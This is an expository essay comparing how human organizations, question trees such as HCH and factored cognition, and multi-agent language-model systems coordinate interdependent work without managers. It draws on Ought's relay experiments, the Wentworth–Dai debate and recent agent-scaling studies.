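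When Chrysler outsourced the windshield wipers for the Jeep Cherokee, it tried to define the interface first by giving the supplier explicit specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. The second attempt succeeded after engineers on both sides got used to meeting in person and phoning each other daily. The companies solved the problem by talking to each other and didn't have to merge under one management.

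An interface can also become outdated. *Making Design Rules* describes a radical innovation in tire manufacturing that required the manufacturer to adapt its product and its organization together as engineering knowledge changed. Tiwana and Safadi (2026), in *Synchronizing Development Teams with Drifting Software Systems*, treat such drift as normal in software and attribute a system's evolution to how its structure and its teams stay aligned. Colfer and Baldwin add that a firm organized strictly around the current design may be unprepared for a rival that rearranges the parts. They recommend that people in fast-moving industries know about more of the system than they work on.

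All this shows that people must design and revise interfaces, but not that those people need authority over everyone else. Colfer and Baldwin found groups of independent companies that had jointly developed tightly integrated products, including military aircraft and scientific instruments. The companies shared a goal that none could reach alone, and they built trust through repeated dealings. By contrast, Polaroid's suppliers of film and batteries for its SX-70 camera were unresponsive, so Polaroid made both itself.

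These alliances coordinated coupled work without a common boss, although each company presumably had its own managers. The lessons come from collaborations that succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such alliances fail.

### Changing who approves the changes

The researchers could test hierarchy more fairly by adapting Foundry's procedure and changing only who approves a pull request. Many teams would build the ambulance app with the same budget, software and mix of skills, and each would be randomly assigned to one of three arrangements. In the first, a lead would approve each request. In the second, the workers whose tasks it affected would decide together. In the third, the team would start with interfaces from a designer who then left, and its members would have to agree on any later changes. Halfway through, every team would learn that the app had to handle severe injuries.

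The costs would have to include the leads' and the designer's time, and the people rating the apps shouldn't know which team made each one. If the teams without leads did as well as the others, the failed pilots probably needed a way to change the plan more than a manager. If the third group kept pace until the new requirement arrived and then fell behind, good interfaces would have replaced a manager only while the goal stayed the same.

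Team size could change the answer. The flash organizations averaged 31 workers, and Kittur and Kraut's results suggest that discussion might work for a team of eight but fail for one of 31. The experiment would therefore need teams of both sizes.

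## How a tree of separate questions handles answers that depend on each other

People in a question tree split a question into subquestions, which others may split again. They communicate only by sending questions down the tree and answers back up, whereas workers in a flash organization could discuss changes to the plan in a shared chat channel.

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) republished a 2016 definition of the idealized tree. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. The imagined Hugh can therefore ask the machine questions too, as can the Hugh imagined in answering those questions, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise specification so far of "a human's enlightened judgment". Nobody can build a perfect imitator, so a practical version would use an AI system's prediction of what Hugh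 would say after consulting the same system.

Suppose Hugh is planning the guidebook's five walks and asks five copies for one walk each. The copy planning the harbour walk asks another copy when the lighthouse path floods. That copy sees only the question about tides, so unless it mentions the walk, they don't know there is one, and they can't know that somebody else is planning a route through the old town. The copy who asked gets the answer but doesn't see the work behind it. In the basic version, the exchange then ends, and any further question goes to a fresh copy who knows only what that question contains.

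### A manager at every fork

Anyone who splits a question divides the work and combines the answers, as a manager would, but sees only the answers to their own subquestions and so lacks a manager's overview. Even Hugh, who has authority over the whole tree, may have read only five paragraphs of it.

Exceptions are harder to handle here than in Galbraith's hierarchy, where a writer who met one referred it to the nearest shared manager. The copy planning the harbour walk could mention the lighthouse detour in its answer, but it has no reason to flag the detour as a problem, because the detour causes problems only for the map and the other walks, which that copy was not told about.

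The tree suits pooled work well. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. One copy can multiply 5,019 by 300, another by 50 and a third by 1. The parent (the person who asked them) adds 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 to get 1,761,669.

Sequential work needs a little more from the parent, who has to put one answer into the next question. Hugh might ask which days the ferry runs, learn that it runs on Saturdays, and then ask which cafés near the landing stage open on Saturdays.

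With reciprocal work, the parent has to do much more. If one copy adds the lighthouse while another draws a map that stops short of it, neither can tell the other. The parent has to notice that the answers conflict, decide which should change, and ask that question again with the missing information included.

The lack of a direct channel is partly deliberate. In Ought's design, each person's job is to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked. If they could also change things that distant branches rely on, it would be less clear what they should do.

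### Where two answers first meet

If each person in a tree splits their question in two until there are eight questions at the bottom, the eight answers form 28 pairs. Somebody can compare the two answers in a pair only where the answers' branches join.

| Where the two answers first meet | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| One level up | 4 |
| Two levels up | 8 |
| At the top | 16 |

The top figure is 16 because each of the four answers in one half pairs with each of the four in the other. Wider trees leave an even larger share of the pairs to the person at the top. That share is about 99% if everyone splits their question into 100, as in Ought's thought experiment.

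Dependence between answers won't matter for most pairs of questions. Where it does, it makes sense to follow Thompson's grouping rule and put both questions in the same branch, but the person dividing the work has to choose the branches before seeing any answers.

The person at the top also gets the least detail. In the eight-question tree, a detail reaches them only if three written answers in a row include it. If each writer includes it 80% of the time, it arrives 51% of the time. Noticing a clash may require a detail from each half of the tree, and if the omissions are independent, both details arrive 26% of the time.

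### Asking again

Suppose the five walks all constrain one another and stop changing after four rounds. The parent makes one call per walk in each round, for a total of 20 calls. Five writers who could talk to each other would need ten links, one for each pair.

Those numbers measure different things, since a link can carry any number of messages. If every pair of writers talked in every round, they would have 40 conversations, so the tree may save messages. Its drawback is that one person has to read all 20 answers and work out what each means for the other four walks. At 45 seconds per answer, that would take all 15 minutes that Ought gives each person.

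A clash between distant branches takes more calls to fix. If the first and last answers in the eight-question tree don't fit, the person at the top has to get one of them changed. In the basic version, a fresh copy takes over the half of the tree containing that answer and may split it again. Splitting it again takes seven calls (one, then two, then four), and any of the new answers might cause another clash.

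In Christiano's later version, strong HCH, people can keep a reference to somebody they have consulted and send that person follow-up questions. The correction then takes three messages, one for each level, and the other answers can stay as they were.

Messages in strong HCH can also contain references to other people in the tree. Hugh could therefore give the harbour and old-town writers a reference to the same mapmaker, which looks like the missing channel. But a message never changes the person who receives it. As Ought explains, it produces a new version of them and leaves the old one available. If the harbour writer tells the mapmaker about the lighthouse, the harbour writer gets a reference to a mapmaker who knows about it. The old-town writer's reference still leads to a mapmaker who doesn't. Somebody has to pass on the new reference, and that is usually the parent. (Some descriptions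 of strong HCH also include a memory that everyone can read and change, which would work more like the guidebook's shared map.)

### Clashes that nobody notices

All this assumes that the parent recognizes a clash. Suppose one walk passes behind the customs house and another comes back along Rope Lane. Both use the same narrow lane, but the parent has never been to the town, so both answers look fine. More generally, Ought acknowledges that people may each do their best, make no mistake they could see, and still miss a failure because "no one can see the big picture".

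The parent can ask more copies to compare the answers in pairs, which takes ten checks for five walks. A checker with a street map would find the lane if both answers mentioned it. But if one answer only describes "a pleasant stroll back to the market", no checker can find the clash by reading it.

Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data that people in the tree can inspect. Someone could then read the questions above their own to find out what their answer is for. But the full tree may be far too large for one person to read, so people would have to split up the inspection too. Ought notes that this is circular, because people could fix the original problem if they could reason well about a huge tree in small pieces, but they may not be able to do that until the problem is fixed.

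### Replies on behalf of the tree

A defender can reply that in the idealized tree, answers come back immediately and anyone can ask as often as they like. The parent's 15 minutes needn't be a limit either, because the parent can hand each round of changes to another copy.

That deals with the number of calls, but more rounds don't help if nobody notices the clash, and the answers may never settle. For example, the two walks could both move out of Rope Lane and meet again in the next street. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines this kind of calling and returning mathematically for language models. It leaves the result undefined if the top call never returns, and its experiments limit the number of steps.

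In another arrangement Ought describes, answers can be revised. When somebody changes an answer, software marks the work of the person who asked for it as stale, and someone has to review that work. If they reword one of their other questions, the software marks the work on that question as stale too. Information about the lighthouse still passes through the parent's work, but nobody has to remember who needs it. The software coordinates the work without a manager, although a person still has to realize that the old-town question needs rewording.

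Summaries needn't lose details, either, because people working in Ought's scheme can use pointers, which stand for pieces of data that they can pass on without reading. The parent can ask whether the harbour draft and the old-town draft use any of the same lanes, and attach pointers to the full drafts. Ought adds that a tree with pointers can in principle run any computer program, so it can represent any pattern of dependence. But this doesn't show that a person with 15 minutes and no view of the whole would know which program to run.

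The most practical reply is to split the work differently. Hugh can put all five walks in one draft and ask a copy to improve it, then give the improved draft to another copy. Each copy sees every walk and can shorten one to make room for another. Ought calls this iteration. It turns reciprocal work into sequential work. It hardly divides the work, since it resembles one person thinking for a long time in short shifts. Iteration works as long as each copy has time to read enough of the draft and improve something, which is realistic for five walks but probably not for the plans of an aircraft.

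### Three ways to lose information

Language models now provide some evidence about these trees, because developers often split long documents among several model calls. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, analyse a simple system in which workers each read one chunk of a text and a manager model combines their notes. They write the share of the ideal score that the system keeps as a product:

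share kept = task × aggregator × model

The task term is what would remain if the workers wrote the best possible notes and an ideal manager combined them. Any loss here comes from splitting the task. The aggregator term is the share of this that the actual manager keeps when given perfect notes. The model term is the share that remains when real workers write the notes.

If the terms are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.75 and the ideal score is 100, the system scores 54. Perfect workers would raise this to 72, and adding an ideal manager would raise it to 80. The remaining 20 points would still be lost, because they depend on connections between chunks that the notes didn't preserve. When this loss dominates, Xu and colleagues call it the "Silo Effect".

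The "best possible notes" have to fit a fixed format or length. Otherwise, each worker could copy out a whole chunk and lose nothing, but the manager would have to read the entire text.

Xu and colleagues tested five models on six tasks with texts of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), using chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference when the task was to look up a value in a list. It helped with finding numbers, answering questions and summarizing, because models handled long texts less reliably when they read them whole. But splitting did poorly when the task was to identify a character whose name was hidden in a script, because the clues were spread throughout and a worker with one scene couldn't identify which of them mattered. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens brought mixed, mostly small gains in the one model they tried it on.

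They also found that better instructions could reduce combining errors. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number, and one worker has 1 and 2 while another has 5 and 9. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in their chunk, the manager gets 2 and 9 and may pick 9. In the researchers' system, a planner model instead instructed each worker to report the two smallest numbers. The manager then has 1, 2, 5 and 9, and can find the correct answer, 2. The workers still didn't communicate, but their instructions were written beforehand to take into account how their answers would be combined.

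The researchers couldn't measure the three terms directly, so they inferred them from how scores changed with chunk size. They also used models from 2024, and splitting may start to help newer models only on longer texts.

They also prove that a divided system must beat a single model on long enough texts if the single model's losses grow faster than the length of the text. The proof assumes that losses from splitting and combining grow no faster than the length. That assumption is reasonable for a list of numbers, but it might fail if every new chunk could affect all the earlier ones, because the number of possible connections would then grow with the square of the length.

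### Models that call themselves

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes something closer to a tree with pointers. The text was stored outside the model as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model initially received only basic information, such as the text's length and a short extract from the beginning. It then wrote code to search the text, split it, send pieces to other model calls and store the answers. Because the text and answers were variables, the model could pass them on without reading them in full.

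*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a more restricted design, in which each call works in its own context and returns only its answer to the parent. The parent gets roughly the same information as a person in basic HCH.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model had to find all the pairs of entries in a long list that met some condition. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and wrong pairs, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1. It scored 43.9 when it could use code on the stored text but make no further model calls, 58.0 with one level of calls below it, and 76.0 with three levels. So most of the improvement came from using code on the stored text, and splitting the work among further model calls added the rest.

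Deeper trees didn't help every model. The score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 23.1 with one level to 21.1 with three because it often made coding errors and the extra levels spread them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and badly formatted answers.

The work in this test is mostly pooled, even though asking for pairs suggests reciprocal dependence. In one run, the task was to list every pair of users who had each asked at least one question of a certain kind. Separate calls classified the questions in batches, and the classification of one question didn't affect any other. Ordinary code then listed the pairs. The division worked, but the model at the top failed to combine the results correctly. It had what was probably the right answer in a variable, but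 it spent several more rounds regenerating the answer and then wrote out a different, wrong one from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing coupled work when they used LongCoT-Mini, a set of hard problems whose subproblems depend on each other. They compared GPT-5.2 alone with the recursive system, then gave the system hints on how to divide the problems.

| Percentage of problems solved | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
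|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did much worse than the undivided model until it had the hints. In logic and chess, it did far better even without them, but it could also run code, which may explain much of that gain. The researchers didn't report results on these problems for a version that could run code but not make further calls.

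With the hints, the system graphed how the subproblems depended on each other and worked through the graph, using a separate call for each subproblem. This seems more like sequential work than like two walks that keep altering each other. In the long-text tests, too, no answer changed the text. These experiments show that a tree can lose connections between its parts and that a better split can recover some of them, but they hardly test whether a parent can reconcile two answers that both have to change. The hints also came from researchers who knew how the problems fitted together, and a person splitting an unfamiliar question may not have that architectural knowledge.

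## Whether the failures of human organizations carry over to factored cognition

In 2018 Ought tried something close to iteration, in which one draft passes from person to person. Volunteers solved programming problems in relay. Each worked for ten minutes and then left, and nobody was in charge of the whole problem.

### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem. Later players also got a shared document of notes and the code written so far.

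The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and spent 48 hours on them. Twenty-five problems had chains of more than five people, and the volunteers solved four.

The relays solved only four of the 40 problems, but most problems got little time. Ought (2018) reported 281 turns, or about seven turns and 70 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes and expected a relay to take substantially longer. Many relays therefore stopped at about the time a single person might have finished. Some of the volunteers couldn't have solved the problems alone either. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient at such problems, since they hadn't made a rigorous comparison and players might improve with practice.

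The longest chain had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. Their program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as missing, and the bug was still there when the last player left. Finding it required understanding both the problem and a large program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. A manager with ten minutes would probably have missed it too. One programmer with a whole afternoon might have found it, and so might a player who spent a turn writing tests, which Ought listed among the strategies that seemed to help.

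Handoffs worked best when the notes gave a clear next step that needed no wider context. One player recalled a problem about prime numbers where the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. On other problems the same player found ten pages of notes with no next step, and sometimes spent the whole turn reading. Players began to label notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and listing tasks. These players were doing part of a manager's job by dividing up the remaining work, but ten minutes later each had to hand the plan to someone who could ignore it.

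### Trees of people

Ought also built Mosaic, a web app in which each participant saw one question and not the rest of the question tree. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and allowed 90 seconds per turn. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

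Ought had expected a human manager to decide who should work on which question next, but this proved harder than it had thought, and Ought used a program instead. The program kept two people from working on the same question, spread the work evenly across the trees and had people answer subquestions before the questions above them. These are rules for assigning and ordering work, and Mosaic did better without a person applying them. But the program didn't check whether somebody had split a question sensibly or whether two answers conflicted.

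In March 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to judging them. *What we do and why* (Ought, 2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and that producing answers to any interesting question took extremely large trees. In the new experiments, two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, read a music review and gave rival answers to a question about it. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers. The judge could ask up to six further questions, each of which produced another pair of rival answers for another judge.

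These trees also grew. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer to its top-level question. Ought had also hoped that good ways of splitting questions would emerge as people played. When they didn't, its staff decided to design them, much as the designers of successful crowd workflows had done.

In a smaller experiment, Ought (2020) had experts do the splitting. They built short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, with quotations as evidence. Each judge saw one step of an argument, and a claim passed only if the judges found every step likely. Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the procedure accepted ten of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. However, Ought picked the best settings for combining the judges' ratings after seeing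 the results. Accuracy was 69% with those settings and 55% with another plausible choice.

Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review shows that they are adults (one has finished college), but the clues are too scattered to fit easily into the short quotation allowed to a critic of the claim. A judge who read the whole review would probably have noticed the error, even without authority over the other judges.

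### The argument from real companies

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, cited the relay experiment in a post attacking problem factorization, another name for the idea behind factored cognition. He presented the post as a rant conveying his intuitions, not his considered view. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that anyone who has done mental work at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide such work.

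Wentworth heard about the relay from a participant. He remembered turns of about five minutes, though he wasn't sure of the figure. As he heard it, the notes were mostly useless, and players made little progress until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. He thought this basically matched the write-up, but the turns lasted ten minutes, and Goldhaber and Evans don't mention a lone solver. They describe players on one problem quickly building on each other's work to reach the right answer. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only a hundred-millionth. Wentworth concluded that people had "utterly failed" to split the problems well, which is a much stronger claim than any in the write-up.

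His main evidence, though, came from companies. An earlier essay of his, *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, describes a car dealership where the marketing department advertises particular cars and the salespeople don't know which ones. When a customer calls about an advertised car, everybody is confused. This happens because the two departments don't sit together or talk much, not because anyone is hiding anything. Even if marketing passed on what it knew, somebody would have to put it in a form the salespeople could use. Wentworth thinks good coordination and good interfaces are scarce almost everywhere.

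The 2022 post adds the case of a business owner, who knows what the business needs, writing a contract with a lawyer, who knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract, which is an argument for not dividing the work. A commenter who had designed hardware in teams of about ten made a similar point. The members had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. The commenter thought the project would have collapsed if 100 people had each spent a tenth of the time on it.

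Another commenter replied that large companies obviously do things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed that some problems split well and gave assembly lines as an example. But a company can give a difficult part to one person for a year, while factored cognition is supposed to work without anyone doing a large share. He also doubted that *every* part of AI alignment could be split, and a single part that people couldn't split without missing something crucial might ruin the result.

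### Wanting the same thing

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that HCH differs from a company in ways that might matter a great deal. One is that everyone in the tree wants the same thing. Dai argued that economic theories of why firms exist and where markets go wrong all depend on people having different interests. If everyone had the same interests, most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist when everyone could be an independent contractor.

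*The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012), a paper on business alliances, makes a distinction that is useful for this disagreement, between cooperation and coordination. Cooperation means pursuing agreed goals while keeping to a shared understanding of what each partner puts in and gets out. It fails when interests diverge and somebody does less than they promised or takes more than their share. Coordination means fitting the partners' actions together. It can fail even when everyone means well, because partners leave out a crucial step, do things at the wrong time or produce parts that don't match. Contracts, monitoring and trust help mainly with cooperation, while coordination needs measures such as better job design, shared conventions and people who can sort out problems as they arise.

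In these terms, Dai's argument is about cooperation and Wentworth's is about coordination. HCH rules out cooperation problems by assumption, but the dealership's problem is coordination. (Economists often use "coordination failure" for problems that Gulati and colleagues would classify under cooperation, which can easily cause misunderstandings here.) Dai also overstated what the economic theories assume. In Garicano's model, for example, nobody cheats or shirks, yet the firm is still a hierarchy.

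Wentworth answered that even allies have to work out who contributed what, a problem called credit assignment. If the guidebook sells badly, all five walk writers may want the next edition to do better and willingly admit mistakes, but they may not know whether visitors disliked the harbour walk, the map or the price. Wentworth had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and didn't try to claim undeserved credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. Dai thought that real workers' incentive to exaggerate their contributions must still explain much of the trouble, and asked how experience with human institutions could show which problems would remain without that incentive.

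A member of the team at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, described two cases among people who trusted each other. Early in the covid pandemic, the commenter's housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. Most of that negotiation stopped once they agreed that anybody could do anything if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. At work, colleagues sometimes put a price on a favour, such as staying late for a meeting, and the answer often revealed a burden that the person asking hadn't known about. Nobody in either case was trying to cheat. The prices helped because they conveyed information without a manager.

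Dai accepted this but saw less of a problem for HCH, which has unlimited free labour to use for finding things out. Wentworth gave this some weight but argued that if more coordinators solved the problem, companies would already spend a large part of their budgets on them, and most don't. He also raised a possible objection to his argument, that managers do the hiring and may avoid coordinators who would compete with them for influence.

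Wentworth also worried that persuasive errors might spread up the tree. Someone far down might abandon their question and send back an urgent message for the person at the top, with a convincing but wrong argument. Each person above who finds it convincing passes it on. In Ought's thought experiment, where everybody can ask 100 questions, there are a million people three levels down. If one in 10,000 makes such a mistake, that level produces 100 mistakes, and the ones that reach the top will tend to be the most persuasive. Shared goals don't prevent this, because nobody needs to intend it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that it could become a major problem, but knew of no strong real-world evidence that it was enough to make teams of agents worthless.

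Only the coordination side of the dispute bears much on whether a tree needs managers. Companies have managers partly to make sure people do their share, which a tree of willing copies doesn't need. The copies' answers still have to fit together, but companies are poor evidence that a manager would solve this, because they already have managers and still have the problem. Somebody at the dealership presumably runs both marketing and sales, yet the salespeople don't know which cars are in the advertisements. A shared list of those cars, in a form the salespeople can read, might help more than another manager.

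### What copies change

Shah's main reply to Wentworth was that procedures are easier to set up when all the workers are copies of one AI model. Developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas each worker in a human organization has to learn how the others do things. The 1,000 or more engineers at the Olsons' telecommunications company spent a combined total of over 2,000 years learning how the program fitted together, while copies of one model might need two years in total.

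Before anyone had played, Shah guessed that a problem needing about five hours from one person would take a relay more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. Shah's impression afterwards was that the players could have done significantly better with a procedure agreed in advance. On this view, the relay shows how strangers work without preparation and is much weaker evidence about well-prepared copies.

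Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if the case for HCH depended on it, proposals should make it central and researchers should already be testing it on people. He rejected another of Shah's suggestions, that trees far larger than any human organization might make new strategies possible. As far as he could see, the problems of bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

Three years earlier, Dai (2019) had argued more broadly, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that copies of an artificial general intelligence that all served one person could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now, because they would greatly reduce coordination costs. *What fully automated firms will look like* goes further and describes a future in which the knowledge of millions of copies is all preserved, shared and given due consideration.

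Such a firm would be very different from a question tree, where the copies start out the same but soon know different things. Being identical helps the copy drawing the map predict what the copy planning the harbour walk would do *given* certain facts, which reduces epistemic interdependence. But the mapmaker doesn't have those facts. Copies also avoid cultural differences, which Gulati and colleagues list as a cause of coordination failure. They still have limited attention, another cause on the list, and a firm that shared everything would give each copy far more to read.

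Wentworth thought that copying people could change a great deal, but that HCH was a terrible way to organize the copies. He imagined that a tree of John Wentworths would politely refuse to take part. He thought that if they could organize themselves, they would form many small teams that worked in person, discuss problems with other teams on forums, and offer bounties for solutions.

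## What controlled experiments with AI agents show

Wentworth and Dai had to argue from companies, where nobody can rerun a project with the same staff and a different structure. Researchers can do this with AI agents by giving copies of one model the same task several times and changing only who talks to whom and who is in charge.

### The same task under five structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

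- a single agent;
- three separate agents, whose outputs were simply joined together;
- three peers who debated for three rounds;
- three agents under an orchestrator;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the agents.

The researchers used nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families on six sets of tasks. One model was withdrawn before the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. The prompts and tools stayed the same, and the researchers tried to give each structure the same total amount of computation, so each member of a team could use less than the single agent.

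Here are the average scores, in percent, for five of the six sets:

| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Software repairs | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Average | 48 | 39 | 49 | 47 |

Kim and colleagues report the differences as relative changes. Orchestrated teams did 80.8% better than the single agent at financial analysis, separate agents did 70.0% worse at crafting, and peers did 9.2% better at web research. On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line jobs, the single agent scored 34%. Separate agents did slightly better, and orchestrated teams did 19.2% worse.

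The last two columns compare a manager with another coordination mechanism, and the results are similar. Peers won on three of the five sets and orchestrated teams on two. Both usually did much better than separate agents, so the agents benefited from having their work checked, but whether a peer or a manager checked it mattered much less. Orchestrated teams were somewhat better at keeping track of facts. Agents overlooked something already established in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, 11.2% among peers and 24.1% when they worked separately.

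Combining an orchestrator with peer communication didn't help. The hybrid teams took about 44 turns per task, compared with 28 for teams with an orchestrator, 26 for teams of peers and 7 for a single agent. They also had the most misread messages and clashing assignments.

The budgets may have been less equal than the researchers intended. They report that the single agent and the orchestrated team had almost the same success rate, but that the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. This is possible only if the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favors the teams.

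### Why the crafting teams failed

To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the wall. But looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

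Financial analysis was different. A single agent went through news and company filings one after another and examined neither in depth. In a team, one agent could read the news while another read the filings and a third studied the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

Crafting is sequential work, which Thompson thought a plan was enough to coordinate, but every team did much worse than the single agent. This doesn't refute Thompson, because no team relied on a plan alone, with each agent doing one fixed step and handing the result to the next. It does raise the question of whether to divide the work at all, which comes before choosing how to coordinate it. A factory gains from dividing a sequence because workers specialize, and because one worker can start the next product while another finishes the last. Copies of a single model have the same skills, and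 here there was only one wall to make, so dividing the job added handoffs without saving any work, and it was better left to one agent.

The teams may also have had less room to improve at crafting, since the single agent was already fairly good at it. But teams helped little or not at all with web research and command-line jobs, even though the single agent scored only 32% and 34% on them.

### Can an equation choose the structure?

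Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their 260 results. It suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. Holding the other terms fixed, the benefit of extra agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. This reaches zero at b = 0.17, or a score of about 45%.

The threshold is uncertain because the 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the threshold a long way in either direction. The 0.236 was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the similarity of results from the same task set. The term that stayed significant after this correction mainly reflects the less surprising fact that teams score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher, although the researchers call the saturation effect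 their most robust finding. The threshold did, however, give correct predictions in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set for software repairs and command-line jobs.

The equation explains about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, has an R² of 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinated added almost nothing to the predictions. The full equation was better at ranking structures, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out combinations.

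One of those coordination measures is error amplification, which Kim and colleagues report as 17.2 times for separate agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. It estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents did, rather than how many more wrong answers they gave. The teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own in the equation, though it had a small one in combination with the single agent's score. Each structure also had one fixed value for all tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of error amplification from that of anything else that differed between the structures.

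The researchers later tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research only. The best team beat the single agent by 7%, 39% and 41% respectively, so teams were still useful with better models. For each model, the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best. The newer models didn't attempt the crafting tasks, so we can't tell whether they would have avoided the losses there.

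### A million steps with no manager

Sequential work can still succeed when it is divided very finely, if the handoffs are good enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

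Each call to GPT-4.1 mini made one move. The model needed only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move to return the next move and the new position. A program then passed the new position to the next call.

Even rare mistakes would ruin a chain this long, so the program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all its mistakes agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

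1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and the program accepts the first answer, the chance of finishing without a mistake is practically zero. If the program instead waits until one answer leads by two votes, the chance is about 35%. With a lead of three, which the researchers used, it is about 99.9%. The program also threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The actual run had no errors, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

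This is close to Thompson's plan for sequential work, with ImageNet's voting added at every step. As with ImageNet, people had done the manager's work beforehand. The researchers had supplied the strategy and defined the steps, and they mostly leave the question of how to divide unfamiliar problems automatically to future work. The puzzle also has no exceptions, and the next worker can get everything they need to know about the work so far from a list of disk positions, whereas some of Ought's relay players inherited ten pages of notes.

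### When the voters share a mistake

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that the same approach failed on a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The model, OpenAI's o4-mini, again had the strategy, but with isolated steps it failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces on each side, even though 11 pieces per side need only 143 moves.

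The model was nearly always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time on a move, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when a three-vote lead is required, and less than a 2% chance when a ten-vote lead is required. Because each worker sees only the current position, neither the worker who made the mistake nor the next one can discover it later.

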